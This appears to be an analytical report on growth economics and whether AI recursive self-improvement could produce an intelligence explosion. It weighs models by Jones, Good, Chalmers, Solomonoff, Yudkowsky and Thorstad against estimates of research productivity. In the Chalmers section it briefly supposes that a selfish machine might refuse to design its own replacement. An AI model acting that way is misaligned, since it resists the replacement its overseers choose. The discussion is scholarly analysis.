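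The economist Paul Romer's influential 1990 model has β = 0, so that a larger research workforce raises the growth rate permanently. Jones objected that this prediction doesn't match the record of industrial countries. His alternative, with a positive β, makes steady growth depend on growing effort. For the growth rate to stay constant, S^λ must rise exactly as fast as A^β. If effort grows at a rate n and technology at a rate g, this means λn = βg, or

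g = λn/β

Technology's growth rate settles at λn/β from any starting point, because above that rate difficulty rises faster than effort and growth slows, while below it growth speeds up. In Jones's model, n ultimately depends on population growth, because a country can't keep increasing the share of its people who do research.

On this steady path, A is proportional to S^(λ/β), so each doubling of research effort eventually produces λ/β doublings of technology. This ratio is the return to research, r. For example, if λ is 1 and β is 2, r is one half, and technology doubles once for every two doublings of effort.

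### What a single large rise in effort does

Suppose λ = 1, β = 3 and research effort grows by 4.5% a year, so that technology grows by 1.5% a year. Now suppose research effort jumps tenfold overnight, then goes back to growing by 4.5% a year.

| Years after the jump | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per year | 15% | 10.7% | 5.3% | 3.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
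| Technology, as a multiple of its level without the jump | 1 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 1.62 | 1.85 | 2.08 | 2.15 |

Growth starts ten times as fast, but most of the boost is gone within a decade. The extra researchers quickly make the improvements that would otherwise have come later, and then face harder problems. Growth eventually returns to its old rate, and the one-off step up leaves technology 10^(1/3), or about 2.15, times as advanced as it would have been.

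The step can still be enormous if β is small. With β = 0.2, a tenfold rise in effort eventually multiplies technology by 10^5, or 100,000, before growth returns to its old rate. With β = 0, growth would stay ten times as fast forever. In *Growth*, a review of such models, Jones (1998) argues that a larger population usually raises either the long-run growth rate or the long-run level of income, depending on the model.

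A sudden tenfold rise would probably produce a smaller initial burst than the one in the table, because research teams that expanded overnight would duplicate more work and recruit less talented people than teams that grew over decades.

Repeated temporary boosts can produce growth that looks permanent. In the United States, research took up a rising share of the economy and people spent more time acquiring skills. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, points out that each increase should have caused a temporary burst of growth, but income per person shows no obvious bursts. If each increase begins before the effect of the last has faded, the bursts merge into steady growth, faster than population growth alone could support. The steady growth of the past century is therefore weak evidence that the same rate can last once the research share stops rising.

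### Measuring how fast ideas get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested whether a constant number of researchers can sustain constant exponential growth. They divided the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it and called the result research productivity (the 2017 working paper describes the method in detail). Research productivity stays constant if β is zero and falls as technology advances if β is positive.

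They estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average earnings of highly educated workers. If firms spend $100 million and these workers earn an average of $100,000, the firms have 1,000 "effective" researchers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, points out that this is not a headcount, because some of the money buys equipment and materials. One advantage of the method is that less talented researchers count for less, because they earn less.

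Computer chips are the best-known case. Since the early 1970s, engineers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, or about 35% growth a year. Chip firms and their equipment suppliers needed about 18 times as much research effort to achieve the same percentage gain in 2014 as in 1971. The increase is eightfold under the most conservative count of research across the whole industry, and 26-fold under the broadest.

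Bloom and colleagues measure progress across the whole US economy by total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. Its growth has slowed somewhat since the 1930s, while research effort has risen 23-fold. Research productivity has therefore fallen 41-fold, halving about every 13 years.

The table gives some of their results from 2017. The last column is 1/β, which equals r if λ = 1.

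| Technology | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | β | Doublings bought by one doubling of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | 6.3 | 0.16 |
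| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 6.8 | 0.15 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Sales of listed firms | three decades | 4-fold | 9-fold | 1.1 | 0.9 |

In the published version, β for the economy is about 3.1, which still gives about 0.3 doublings of productivity per doubling of research effort. Chip makers get about five doublings of density from the same increase in effort.

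Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, even though β, which measures how much difficulty rises with each percentage gain, is by far the smallest for chips. Productivity fell faster because chip research grew so quickly and yielded so many of these gains. Computing is useful almost everywhere, so firms kept paying for better chips as they became harder to make.

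With a fixed research workforce, the economy's productivity growth would halve by the time productivity had risen 25%, if β is 3.1. Growth in chip density would halve only after density had risen 32-fold. If chip research had stayed at its 1971 level, the equation implies that density would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014, and its growth would have slowed to 9% a year. Density actually doubled every two years, rising about three-million-fold.

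All these values of β assume λ = 1, but uncertainty about duplication doesn't affect r where growth is steady, because r is then the growth rate of technology divided by that of research effort. If λ were 0.5, the same data would imply a β half as large and the same r. Choosing a different positive λ also can't make a positive β negative.

For crops, the table counts only research on better seeds. If research on pests and weeds is included, research productivity still falls for corn, soybeans and wheat, but rises for cotton, giving cotton a β of −0.9. Taken literally, this value implies that a fixed team of cotton researchers could drive yields to infinity in finite time. This illustrates how unreliable β can be for a single crop over forty years, especially as weather, pests and farmers' choices also affect yields.

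Medical research has also become harder overall, though not in every period. The number of new drugs that US regulators approve each year has barely changed, while research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014. Research productivity had fallen to an eleventh of its 1970 level by 2007, but then recovered to about a fifth. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues counted the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial. This figure rose considerably in the decade before 1985, then fell from more than 8 in 1985 to just over 1 in 2006. A new field may become easier before it becomes harder, perhaps because its early discoveries are mainly tools.

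"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also examines listed US firms, in case its chosen industries were unusual. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of the firms, by around 10% a year on average. The paper's measure of new ideas, growth in a firm's sales or workforce, is crude, but fewer than 5% of the firms had nearly constant research productivity.

In Kremer's loop, a 1% improvement in technology adds about 3% to the number of potential inventors. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, the extra inventors would not quite make up for the rising difficulty of finding ideas, so growth would be slightly slower than exponential. This β comes from the modern United States and may not apply to farming societies, but if ideas do get harder to find that fast, each 1% improvement must add at least 3.1% more inventors to keep growth exponential.

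### Whether these figures measure ideas

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* column questions why a researcher should be expected to deliver constant percentage growth. In absolute terms, research productivity rose: by 2014 each chip researcher was adding roughly 165,000 times as many transistors per chip each year as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. But percentage growth is the right benchmark for a singularity, which requires the growth rate itself to rise.

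Another objection is that research effort may be spreading across more products. *Growth Without Scale Effects* (Young 1995) gives the example of contraceptives. As the number of types grows, so does the research needed to keep improving all of them, so total research can rise without speeding up growth. Research productivity could then fall across the economy while staying constant for each product. This possibility was a major reason for studying individual products, and the falls in research productivity for chips and most crops are strong evidence against the objection.

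The difficulty may instead lie with particular firms. The blog Nintil points out that research productivity falls far more if the chip calculation includes only Intel, and asks whether some companies are getting worse at research. The fall is 347-fold for Intel alone and 18-fold for the whole industry. But Intel was a young company in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's chip research, so its figure mostly reflects its growth from a small firm into a giant. The industry-wide figure largely avoids this problem. Established firms may also spend more on research that protects their market position, which Bloom and colleagues accept as a possible explanation for part of the decline.

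The most serious challenge comes from Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They argue that Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from growth, which also depends on regulation, competition and much else. Since β can differ for each industry and period, it can always be chosen to fit the data. Fort and colleagues instead use US census data on firms from 1977 to 2021 to study two stages separately, from research to patents and from patents to growth.

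They found no general decline at either stage. Patents per dollar of research rose, whether or not they were weighted by how often later patents cite them. In 1977, a firm that doubled its research spending could expect about 20% more patents, and by 2016 about 39% more. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken. The growth left over after accounting for patents fell, especially after 2002. Among listed firms alone, patents per research dollar fell, which suggests that studies of those firms miss a growing share of American invention.

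These findings are good evidence against the view that researchers are running out of ideas altogether, but they don't show that a fixed research budget can sustain exponential growth. Suppose a firm holds 1,000 patents and adds 100 a year, so its stock grows by 10%. Once it holds 2,000, the same 100 patents add only 5%. To keep the stock growing at 10% on the same budget, patents per dollar would have to double whenever the stock doubled. If patents are a fair unit of technology, the ideas production function predicts a smaller rise than that for a β between 0 and 1. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that many ideas are never patented, and that these could be more important for growth and harder to find.

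Other influences on growth could have made the estimate of β for the economy too high. But slower productivity growth accounts for less than a factor of two of the 41-fold fall in research productivity, and the rest comes from the 23-fold rise in research effort. If β were zero, that rise should have made growth 23 times as fast, and other causes would have had to cancel nearly all of the increase. It is much more plausible that they biased the estimate somewhat than that the true β is zero.

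If research is the main constraint on growth, a large number of artificial researchers could do much to relieve it. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that this conclusion depends on Bloom and colleagues being right. The group employs Goldschlag, who co-wrote the patent study. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. In that case, more researchers would produce more inventions, but a smaller share of the gain would reach the economy.

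### Whether new combinations can outrun difficulty

Most inventions combine existing ones, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950, and a thousand make almost half a million. In a 1998 paper on "recombinant growth", the economist Martin Weitzman used this to model knowledge that builds on itself. Since someone has to test each promising combination, he concluded that the ultimate limit on growth would be people's capacity to turn possible ideas into something useful, rather than the supply of ideas.

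Even if testing took no effort, more combinations would not necessarily mean faster progress. In Charles Jones's model, ideas are recipes made from a set of ingredients. With n ingredients there are 2^n possible recipes, so each new ingredient doubles the number. Progress depends on how good the best recipe is. If very good recipes are rare enough, for example if recipe quality follows an exponential distribution, the best of N recipes improves only in proportion to log N. The logarithm of 2^n is proportional to n, so each new ingredient improves the best recipe by about the same amount. Exponential growth then still requires the number of ingredients to grow exponentially.

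Growth is much faster if outstanding recipes are more common. Suppose the quality of the best of N recipes is proportional to a power of N, such as the square root. Each new ingredient then multiplies that quality by a constant factor, so if the number of ingredients grows exponentially, quality grows double-exponentially. Recombination can therefore produce anything from steady growth to extreme acceleration, depending on how rare the best ideas are and how easily researchers can find them.

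The historical record supports the less explosive case. Inventors in the 20th century had a fast-growing stock of ideas to combine, yet measured research productivity fell, even though it already includes any benefit from combining them. Recombination helps explain why ideas have not run out, but it can't be added to the estimates as an extra source of acceleration. Much cheaper testing could still change the result.

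### When a new technology takes over

Kurzweil gives another reason to expect progress to keep accelerating. A single technology usually improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits. He argues that as one technology stalls, the pressure to replace it grows until another takes over and progress resumes. In computing, vacuum tubes replaced relays, transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors.

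The chip data partly support Kurzweil. Transistor counts doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, despite repeated predictions that the trend was about to end. But his argument leaves out that research effort had to increase 18-fold to keep the growth rate constant. Better chips also gave designers better computers for designing the next ones, but this did not fully offset the growing difficulty.

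The chip data all come from the era of integrated circuits, so they can't show whether moving to a new kind of technology makes research easier again. The economy-wide figures are a better test. Since the 1930s the United States has gained technologies such as jet engines, semiconductors, the internet and gene editing, yet research productivity still fell 41-fold. New technologies have kept growth going, but only with far more research.

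Chip density nevertheless grew at a nearly constant exponential rate, because research effort rose by about 0.2% for each 1% gain in density, just enough to keep the rate from falling. If effort had responded more strongly to progress, for instance because the technology itself supplied the researchers, the rate would have risen.

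## How recursive self-improvement is meant to keep the acceleration going

Better chips do not produce more chip designers, so chip firms had to pay for the extra research effort themselves. But if AI systems could do AI research, each improvement in AI would also add to the research effort available for the next one. This feedback, usually called recursive self-improvement, is the main reason to think that progress could keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers stopped growing.

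### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, set out the basic argument. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, predicted that an "explosion" would "clearly occur" once people put a good enough machine to work designing a better one. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its best-known form, which runs roughly as follows:

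1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on.
5. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

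The first four steps can all be true while the conclusion is false, because a better machine can be better by any amount, however small. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, which designs one that is 5% more intelligent, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is better than its designer and the series never ends, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the first machine's. Progress would also slow down if every generation gained 10% but took twice as long as the one before.

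### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) restated the argument and added the missing step. He expects human-level AI within centuries, AI more intelligent than any human within decades of that, and superintelligence within decades more. By superintelligence he means AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. All three predictions assume that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

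Chalmers supports the first prediction by arguing that engineers could eventually copy the workings of a brain or evolve intelligence artificially. He supports the second by arguing that engineers can usually extend a method that works. The third depends on his proportionality thesis, that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises at least in proportion. If every system can design one that is 10% more intelligent, intelligence increases a hundredfold within 49 generations. The thesis therefore only has to hold over a limited range, not all the way to infinity.

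The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that his argument already excludes this, because it requires every generation to exceed the last by at least a fixed amount. This is logically correct, but the whole dispute then becomes whether that requirement is realistic.

Chalmers has little evidence for the thesis that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He argues that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person led to the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries. He also doubts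 that the difference in design ability was small, and notes that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Both replies are convincing, so the example suggests at most that the thesis held once.

The thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence. If intelligence doubles every generation on one scale, it rises by a fixed amount on the logarithm of that scale, so its percentage growth there keeps falling. Chalmers therefore limits the claim to scales that match ordinary intuitions about intelligence. He also offers a version that replaces intelligence with any ability that amplifies itself, such as programming. This version is easier to test, but programming ability could explode without much improvement in other abilities, such as scientific reasoning. Cunningham and colleagues similarly suggest that AI could improve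 very quickly at optimising AI research benchmarks but much less at the broader tasks that matter to the economy.

Chalmers thinks a lack of motivation is the obstacle most likely to prevent an explosion. People might decide not to build such systems, or the systems might not want to create successors. Good (1962) had already suggested that if a selfish machine refused to design its own replacement, people could let it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

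### What closing the loop changes

The ideas production function makes it possible to say exactly how strong the feedback has to be. In that equation, dA/dt = S^λ · A^(1−β), people have so far supplied the research effort S. If AI systems do all the research, S can depend on the technology A itself. Let A be the efficiency of AI software. When A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many artificial researchers, so S is proportional to A. Putting A in place of S gives

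dA/dt = A^λ · A^(1−β) = A^(1+λ−β)

This is again the equation for linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth, now with ε = λ − β. Technology reaches a singularity if λ is greater than β, that is, if the return to research, r = λ/β, is greater than 1. Each doubling of technology doubles research effort, which eventually produces r further doublings of technology, so if r is above 1, each doubling leads to more than one other.

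A singularity is therefore possible despite rising difficulty, as long as β is smaller than λ. Full automation of research doesn't guarantee one, so self-improvement alone doesn't justify Good's "unquestionably".

Two cases with λ = 1 show the difference. If β = 0.8, then r = 1.25, and each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. If β = 1.25, then r = 0.8, and each doubling takes 1.19 times as long. The table gives the total time for different numbers of doublings, as a multiple of the time the first one takes.

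| Doublings of technology | r = 1.25 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 5 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 10 | 25 |
| 20 | 7.2 | 20 | 164 |
| 30 | 7.6 | 30 | 951 |
| Infinitely many | 7.7 | never | never |

At r = 1.25, technology becomes infinite after 7.7 times the length of the first doubling, while at r = 0.8 it never does. The two cases still look much alike after two doublings, which together take 1.9 times the length of the first doubling at r = 1.25 and 2.2 times at r = 0.8.

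A loop with r = 0.8 can still produce a large burst of progress. Suppose technology has been doubling once a year, and full automation cuts the next doubling to a tenth of a year. The first 14 doublings then take about five and a half years and improve technology about 16,000-fold, compared with about 44-fold at the old pace. The 15th doubling takes more than a year, so progress is then slower than it was before automation, and it keeps slowing.

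The burst fades only because better software is the only thing adding to research effort. If the number of computers running artificial researchers also grows, at a rate n, technology's growth rate settles at r·n/(1 − r). If people do the research and their number grows at the same rate n, it settles at r·n. Replacing human researchers with artificial ones that improve their own software therefore multiplies the long-run growth rate by 1/(1 − r), or fivefold at r = 0.8. This one-off increase in the growth rate gets larger without limit as r approaches 1. At r = 1, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so progress accelerates forever but technology stays finite at every date.

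### Solomonoff's date for infinite progress

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used two equations for the loop and derived a date for infinite progress from them. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community counting as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and R the yearly spending on artificial researchers. Then

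dc/dt = R·x

growth rate of x = a·c

In the first equation, money buys more artificial researchers as computing gets cheaper. In the second, a community twice as large makes computing cheaper twice as fast. Solomonoff set a at 0.173, so that the human community alone would halve the cost of computing every four years. Together the equations give

dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the c² term dominates and growth is hyperbolic. R = 0.1 means that yearly spending would buy a tenth of the human community's capacity at the starting price. At that rate, the community becomes infinite after about 11 years. Spending ten times as much cuts this to 4.6 years, and spending a tenth as much extends it to 21.5 years. A hundredfold difference in spending therefore changes the wait by less than a factor of five.

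Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost about $10 million in 1985 and would become a thousand times cheaper over 40 years. Ten thousand such machines, roughly equal to the whole computer science community, would then cost $100 million in 2025. If another $10 million were spent each year, his equations would reach infinity around 2036. He thought an infinity of this kind usually means that the equations have stopped being valid, and predicted instead that the community would grow at least 100-fold in those 11 years.

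His equations leave out diminishing returns, because a fixed community goes on halving the cost of computing every four years however cheap it already is. If computing power per dollar gets harder to improve at the same rate as chip density (β = 0.2), including diminishing returns only delays the singularity from about 11 years to between 14 and 15. With λ = 1, this model also has a singularity whenever β is below 1, which is the same condition as r exceeding 1. The singularity would disappear with the β of 3.1 measured for the US economy.

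A bigger weakness is the model's assumption that hardware as powerful as a brain can already do a scientist's work. Solomonoff knew that this required a general theory of problem solving, which he thought might take 1 to 50 years to find. Without suitable software, cheaper computers would not add to the research community, and the loop would never start.

### Faster, more numerous or better

AI research effort can increase because machines think faster, become more numerous, or think better. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed of progress, because they duplicate some of one another's work. If each researcher instead works twice as fast, the same team finishes the same work in half the time, so progress is twice as fast unless the team has to wait for something else, such as an experiment.

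Extra machines are still valuable because they are cheap to copy. Training the first very intelligent machine may be expensive, but Solomonoff points out that its memory can then be copied directly into the next one. He also suspected that a single large machine would be more productive than many separate ones. Scientists have to communicate through speech, which carries little information, while every part of a large machine could have rapid access to every other part. Making the machine n times larger might then increase its scientific output by much more than a factor of n. That would put λ above 1, whereas the usual assumption is that duplicated work keeps it below 1, but Solomonoff had no measurements to support this.

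Good's argument is about machines that think better. In chess, for example, better methods have produced stronger play on less hardware. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares IBM's Deep Blue, rated around 2,700 and running at 11.8 billion operations per second, with the later program Deep Rybka 3, rated 3,202 and running at 2.4 billion. Deep Rybka 3 was about 500 points stronger on a fifth of the computing power.

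If artificial researchers get better at their work as A rises, research effort can grow faster than A, and the loop can explode at a lower r. For example, if doubling A quadrupled useful effort, r would only have to exceed one half. Cunningham and colleagues account for this by adding the strengths of two feedback loops. The first runs directly from algorithmic efficiency to further gains in efficiency, and the second runs through the capabilities of AI systems. The second loop's strength is the product of the elasticities of its links, and acceleration sustains itself if the combined strength of the two loops is above 1.

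For example, at β = 1.25 the direct loop has a strength of 1 − β, or −0.25. Suppose that 1% more efficient algorithms make AI systems 1% more capable, and that this speeds up algorithmic progress by 1.5%. The loop through capabilities then has a strength of 1.5, which brings the total to 1.25, so progress accelerates even though r is only 0.8. If the effect of capabilities on progress later fell from 1.5% to 1%, the total would be 0.75 and growth would slow.

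Greater speed shortens the time between generations, which better thinking alone does not do. Chalmers notes that a "speed explosion" and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other, but that they work particularly well together. If each generation is 10% more intelligent and takes two years, a hundredfold increase in intelligence takes 98 years. If each generation is also twice as fast as the last, the same 49 generations take less than four years, and infinitely many would fit into four years. The shrinking time between generations turns what would otherwise be exponential growth into a singularity. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would stop the process before it got that far.

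### Returns to reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky recasts the question as one of returns on investment. An AI system can invest its thinking in larger, faster or better-designed successors, and he asks how much additional thinking it gets back. He illustrates this with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction to sustain itself, in Chicago in 1942. Physicists use k for the average number of neutrons that each neutron gives rise to through fission. A reaction with k below 1 dies out, and one with k above 1 grows. He then describes three possibilities for AI:

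- In an "intelligence fizzle", k is well below 1. Most problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance, so reinvestment soon yields almost nothing.
- In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. AI gradually raises the growth rate of the world economy, much as earlier technologies did, and no single system contributes more than a small part of the progress.
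- In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1, and a system can reinvest its gains quickly, without first having to build new chip factories.

In the scenario where self-improvement fizzles out, an effort w yields a gain of log w, and reinvesting that gain yields log(w + log w). With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, reinvestment raises the gain from 6.908 to 6.915, and further reinvestment changes almost nothing.

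In the Chicago reactor, k was only 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because the reaction depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that emerge after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI, rewriting software is roughly like the immediate neutrons, and building factories is roughly like the delayed ones.

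If k stays constant above 1 and every generation takes the same time, growth is only exponential, however fast. Yudkowsky's "explosion" is therefore a claim about how quickly AI could far surpass humans, and it could be true without a mathematical singularity.

He favours the explosive view because human brains have barely changed throughout recorded history. Farmers, scientists and engineers reinvested their gains in better tools and more knowledge, but they couldn't enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or redesign how their brains work. An AI system could make all three kinds of improvement to itself. This is a good reason to doubt that the human record sets an upper limit on the feedback, but r might still not exceed 1, because better minds would also face harder problems.

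The historical evidence Yudkowsky collects is mixed. A fixed chess program needs exponentially more computing power for a linear rise in its rating. But evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving brains did not obviously require exponentially more selection. That comparison uses only two intervals, and natural selection works very differently from a research team. Yudkowsky warns against picking whichever historical curve seems most similar to AI. He would rather model separately how performance depends on computing power, speed and design quality, because no single growth law fits all his examples.

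### Automation, acceleration and infinity

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things. Two researchers who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examined these uses in a 2026 note published by METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI. They find that everyone means the capabilities of AI models feed back in some way into improving models. For some, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, any such feedback is enough. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Favaro and Clark, writing in 2026, require AI to improve itself with full autonomy.

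Under the loosest definition, recursive self-improvement began when programmers first used AI to help write AI software, while under the strictest it may not begin for years. Neither definition would settle whether progress will keep accelerating, so the two researchers avoid the term and ask how strong the feedback is.

Cunningham and colleagues separate three claims that often go by the same name:

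- Research is automatable when AI systems can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. Companies might still employ people, because of regulation or because new technology takes time to spread.
- Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI progress speeds up although human labour, computing power and other outside inputs do not grow.
- In an intelligence explosion, as they define it, AI capabilities become infinite in finite time. Chalmers uses the same words for a rapid rise to superintelligence, which can be finite.

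Automation does not always lead to acceleration, as the case with r = 0.8 shows. Progress can also accelerate without complete automation if a constant number of people work with AI systems that make them more and more productive, as long as the tasks left to people do not hold it back. Acceleration can sustain itself for a long time without reaching infinity, for instance if r starts above 1 and later falls below it, or if each round of development has a minimum length.

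### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He rejects the claim that their intelligence will then grow exponentially or hyperbolically until they surpass people by orders of magnitude. He gives five reasons, and the replies to some are much better than the replies to others.

He argues that such growth is inherently implausible, so the burden of proof is not met by showing that it is possible or offering a few suggestive examples. He is right to demand strong evidence from anyone who confidently predicts a singularity. But large increases in growth rates have happened before, and the immediate question, whether r exceeds 1 in AI research, is less exotic. For chip density, each doubling of research effort has produced about five doublings. Chalmers also thinks that sceptics must say which step of the argument fails.

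Thorstad also argues that ideas become harder to find, and he compares this to fishing in a pond. People catch the fish in the shallows first, which leaves the deeper, warier ones. Artificial researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from whoever is working on it. He adds that even small declines in research productivity add up to a very large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

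But research effort also compounds. If λ = 1 and β = 0.8, then after technology improves a thousandfold, a given percentage gain requires about 250 times as much effort. A closed loop supplies 1,000 times as much, so growth is about four times as fast. With β = 1.25, the same gain requires about 5,600 times as much effort, and growth falls to 18% of its original rate. Thorstad measures research productivity with research inputs held fixed, but in a closed loop they grow as technology improves. His objection is decisive only if β is larger than λ.

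His next objection is that bottlenecks would limit the speedup. If nine-tenths of a process can run arbitrarily fast but the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Making hardware also requires mines, factories and power plants, and he finds it implausible that all of them could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. If such a limit were permanent, automation would produce only a one-off step up.

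Of the objections, the one that bottlenecks would hold back the acceleration has the least satisfactory answer. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI system, unlike a pile of uranium, would look for ways around whatever was holding it back, but it might not find one. Researchers writing for METR consider possible shortages of data, computing power and experiments, and don't find overwhelming evidence for any of them, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. However, weak evidence for a bottleneck doesn't show that there isn't one.

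Another objection appeals to physical limits. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing them more densely makes it hard to keep a circuit from overheating, and that a new chip plant costs billions of dollars. Chalmers accepts that physics limits both speed and intelligence, but thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near those limits. His view rules out literal infinity but allows a very large rise, and Thorstad's examples don't show how large it could be.

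Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Neil Thompson and colleagues studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and models of underground oil reservoirs, and found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, from 3,500 to 114 billion, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

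How strong this objection is depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. In chess's Elo rating system, each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad invites defenders to name a plausible measure that does grow exponentially. One candidate is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, which Cunningham and colleagues list among the common measures of capability and which has grown exponentially for several years. Whichever scale is used, the loop depends on how quickly research output rises with technology. Thorstad would still be right if output rose only with the logarithm of A, because any positive β would then eventually slow progress.

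Thorstad also examines the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom treats AI's rate of improvement as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement, and argues that effort could be high while recalcitrance stays low. In one of his models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has risen a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. He suggests that recalcitrance might be low because engineers could simplify the first computer copy of a human brain to make it run faster, or because a system trained on a small database could then absorb the whole Library of Congress.

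Thorstad finds both improvements plausible but sees no reason to expect either to lead to superintelligence. A system can absorb the Library of Congress only once, and Bostrom concedes that improvements to brain copies may soon bring diminishing returns. If r is below 1, such gains add a few steps, and progress slows again after each. If r is above 1, they make the singularity arrive sooner, but the loop would reach it without them.

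## How strong the feedback is in AI software research

Nobody has yet observed AI systems doing all of AI research, so researchers estimate the strength of the feedback from past software improvements made by people. If AI systems took over the research while hardware stayed fixed, progress would accelerate if r, the return to research, were above 1. Most central estimates of r for software fall between 0.8 and 1.6, and their error ranges usually include 1.

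### Chess engines and other software

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) used the open-source chess program Stockfish to show how inaccurate this method can be. They converted Stockfish's gains in Elo rating between 2013 and 2024 into equivalent gains in speed, at about 99 points per doubling of speed. They measured research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day on proposed changes.

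Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the first by the second gives an r of about 2.4. But this estimate is only reliable once both are growing steadily, so Erdil and colleagues fitted the whole ideas production function to 255 measurements of efficiency. Their version allows for random variation and sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions. The best fit has β = 0.48 and λ = 0.39, which makes r only 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. At that r, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year, which means that much of the actual 55% was temporary.

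They had far less data for four other kinds of software. For each, they had one average rate of improvement and measured research effort by the number of people who published papers on the subject. They started with a range of possible values for r, from 0.03 to 37, and used the data to narrow it. The table gives the results. The range for chess is a 90% interval calculated from the standard error.

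| Software | r by simple division | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2.4 | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 |
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, data needed | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Logic solvers (SAT) | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

Only the range for SAT solvers, programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true, lies entirely above 1, and that estimate has the weakest basis. Erdil and colleagues inferred the solvers' rate of improvement from another paper's remark that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, and from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware. The estimate for computer vision has a better source, but it depends on a count of authors, some of whom may not have worked on making vision systems more efficient.

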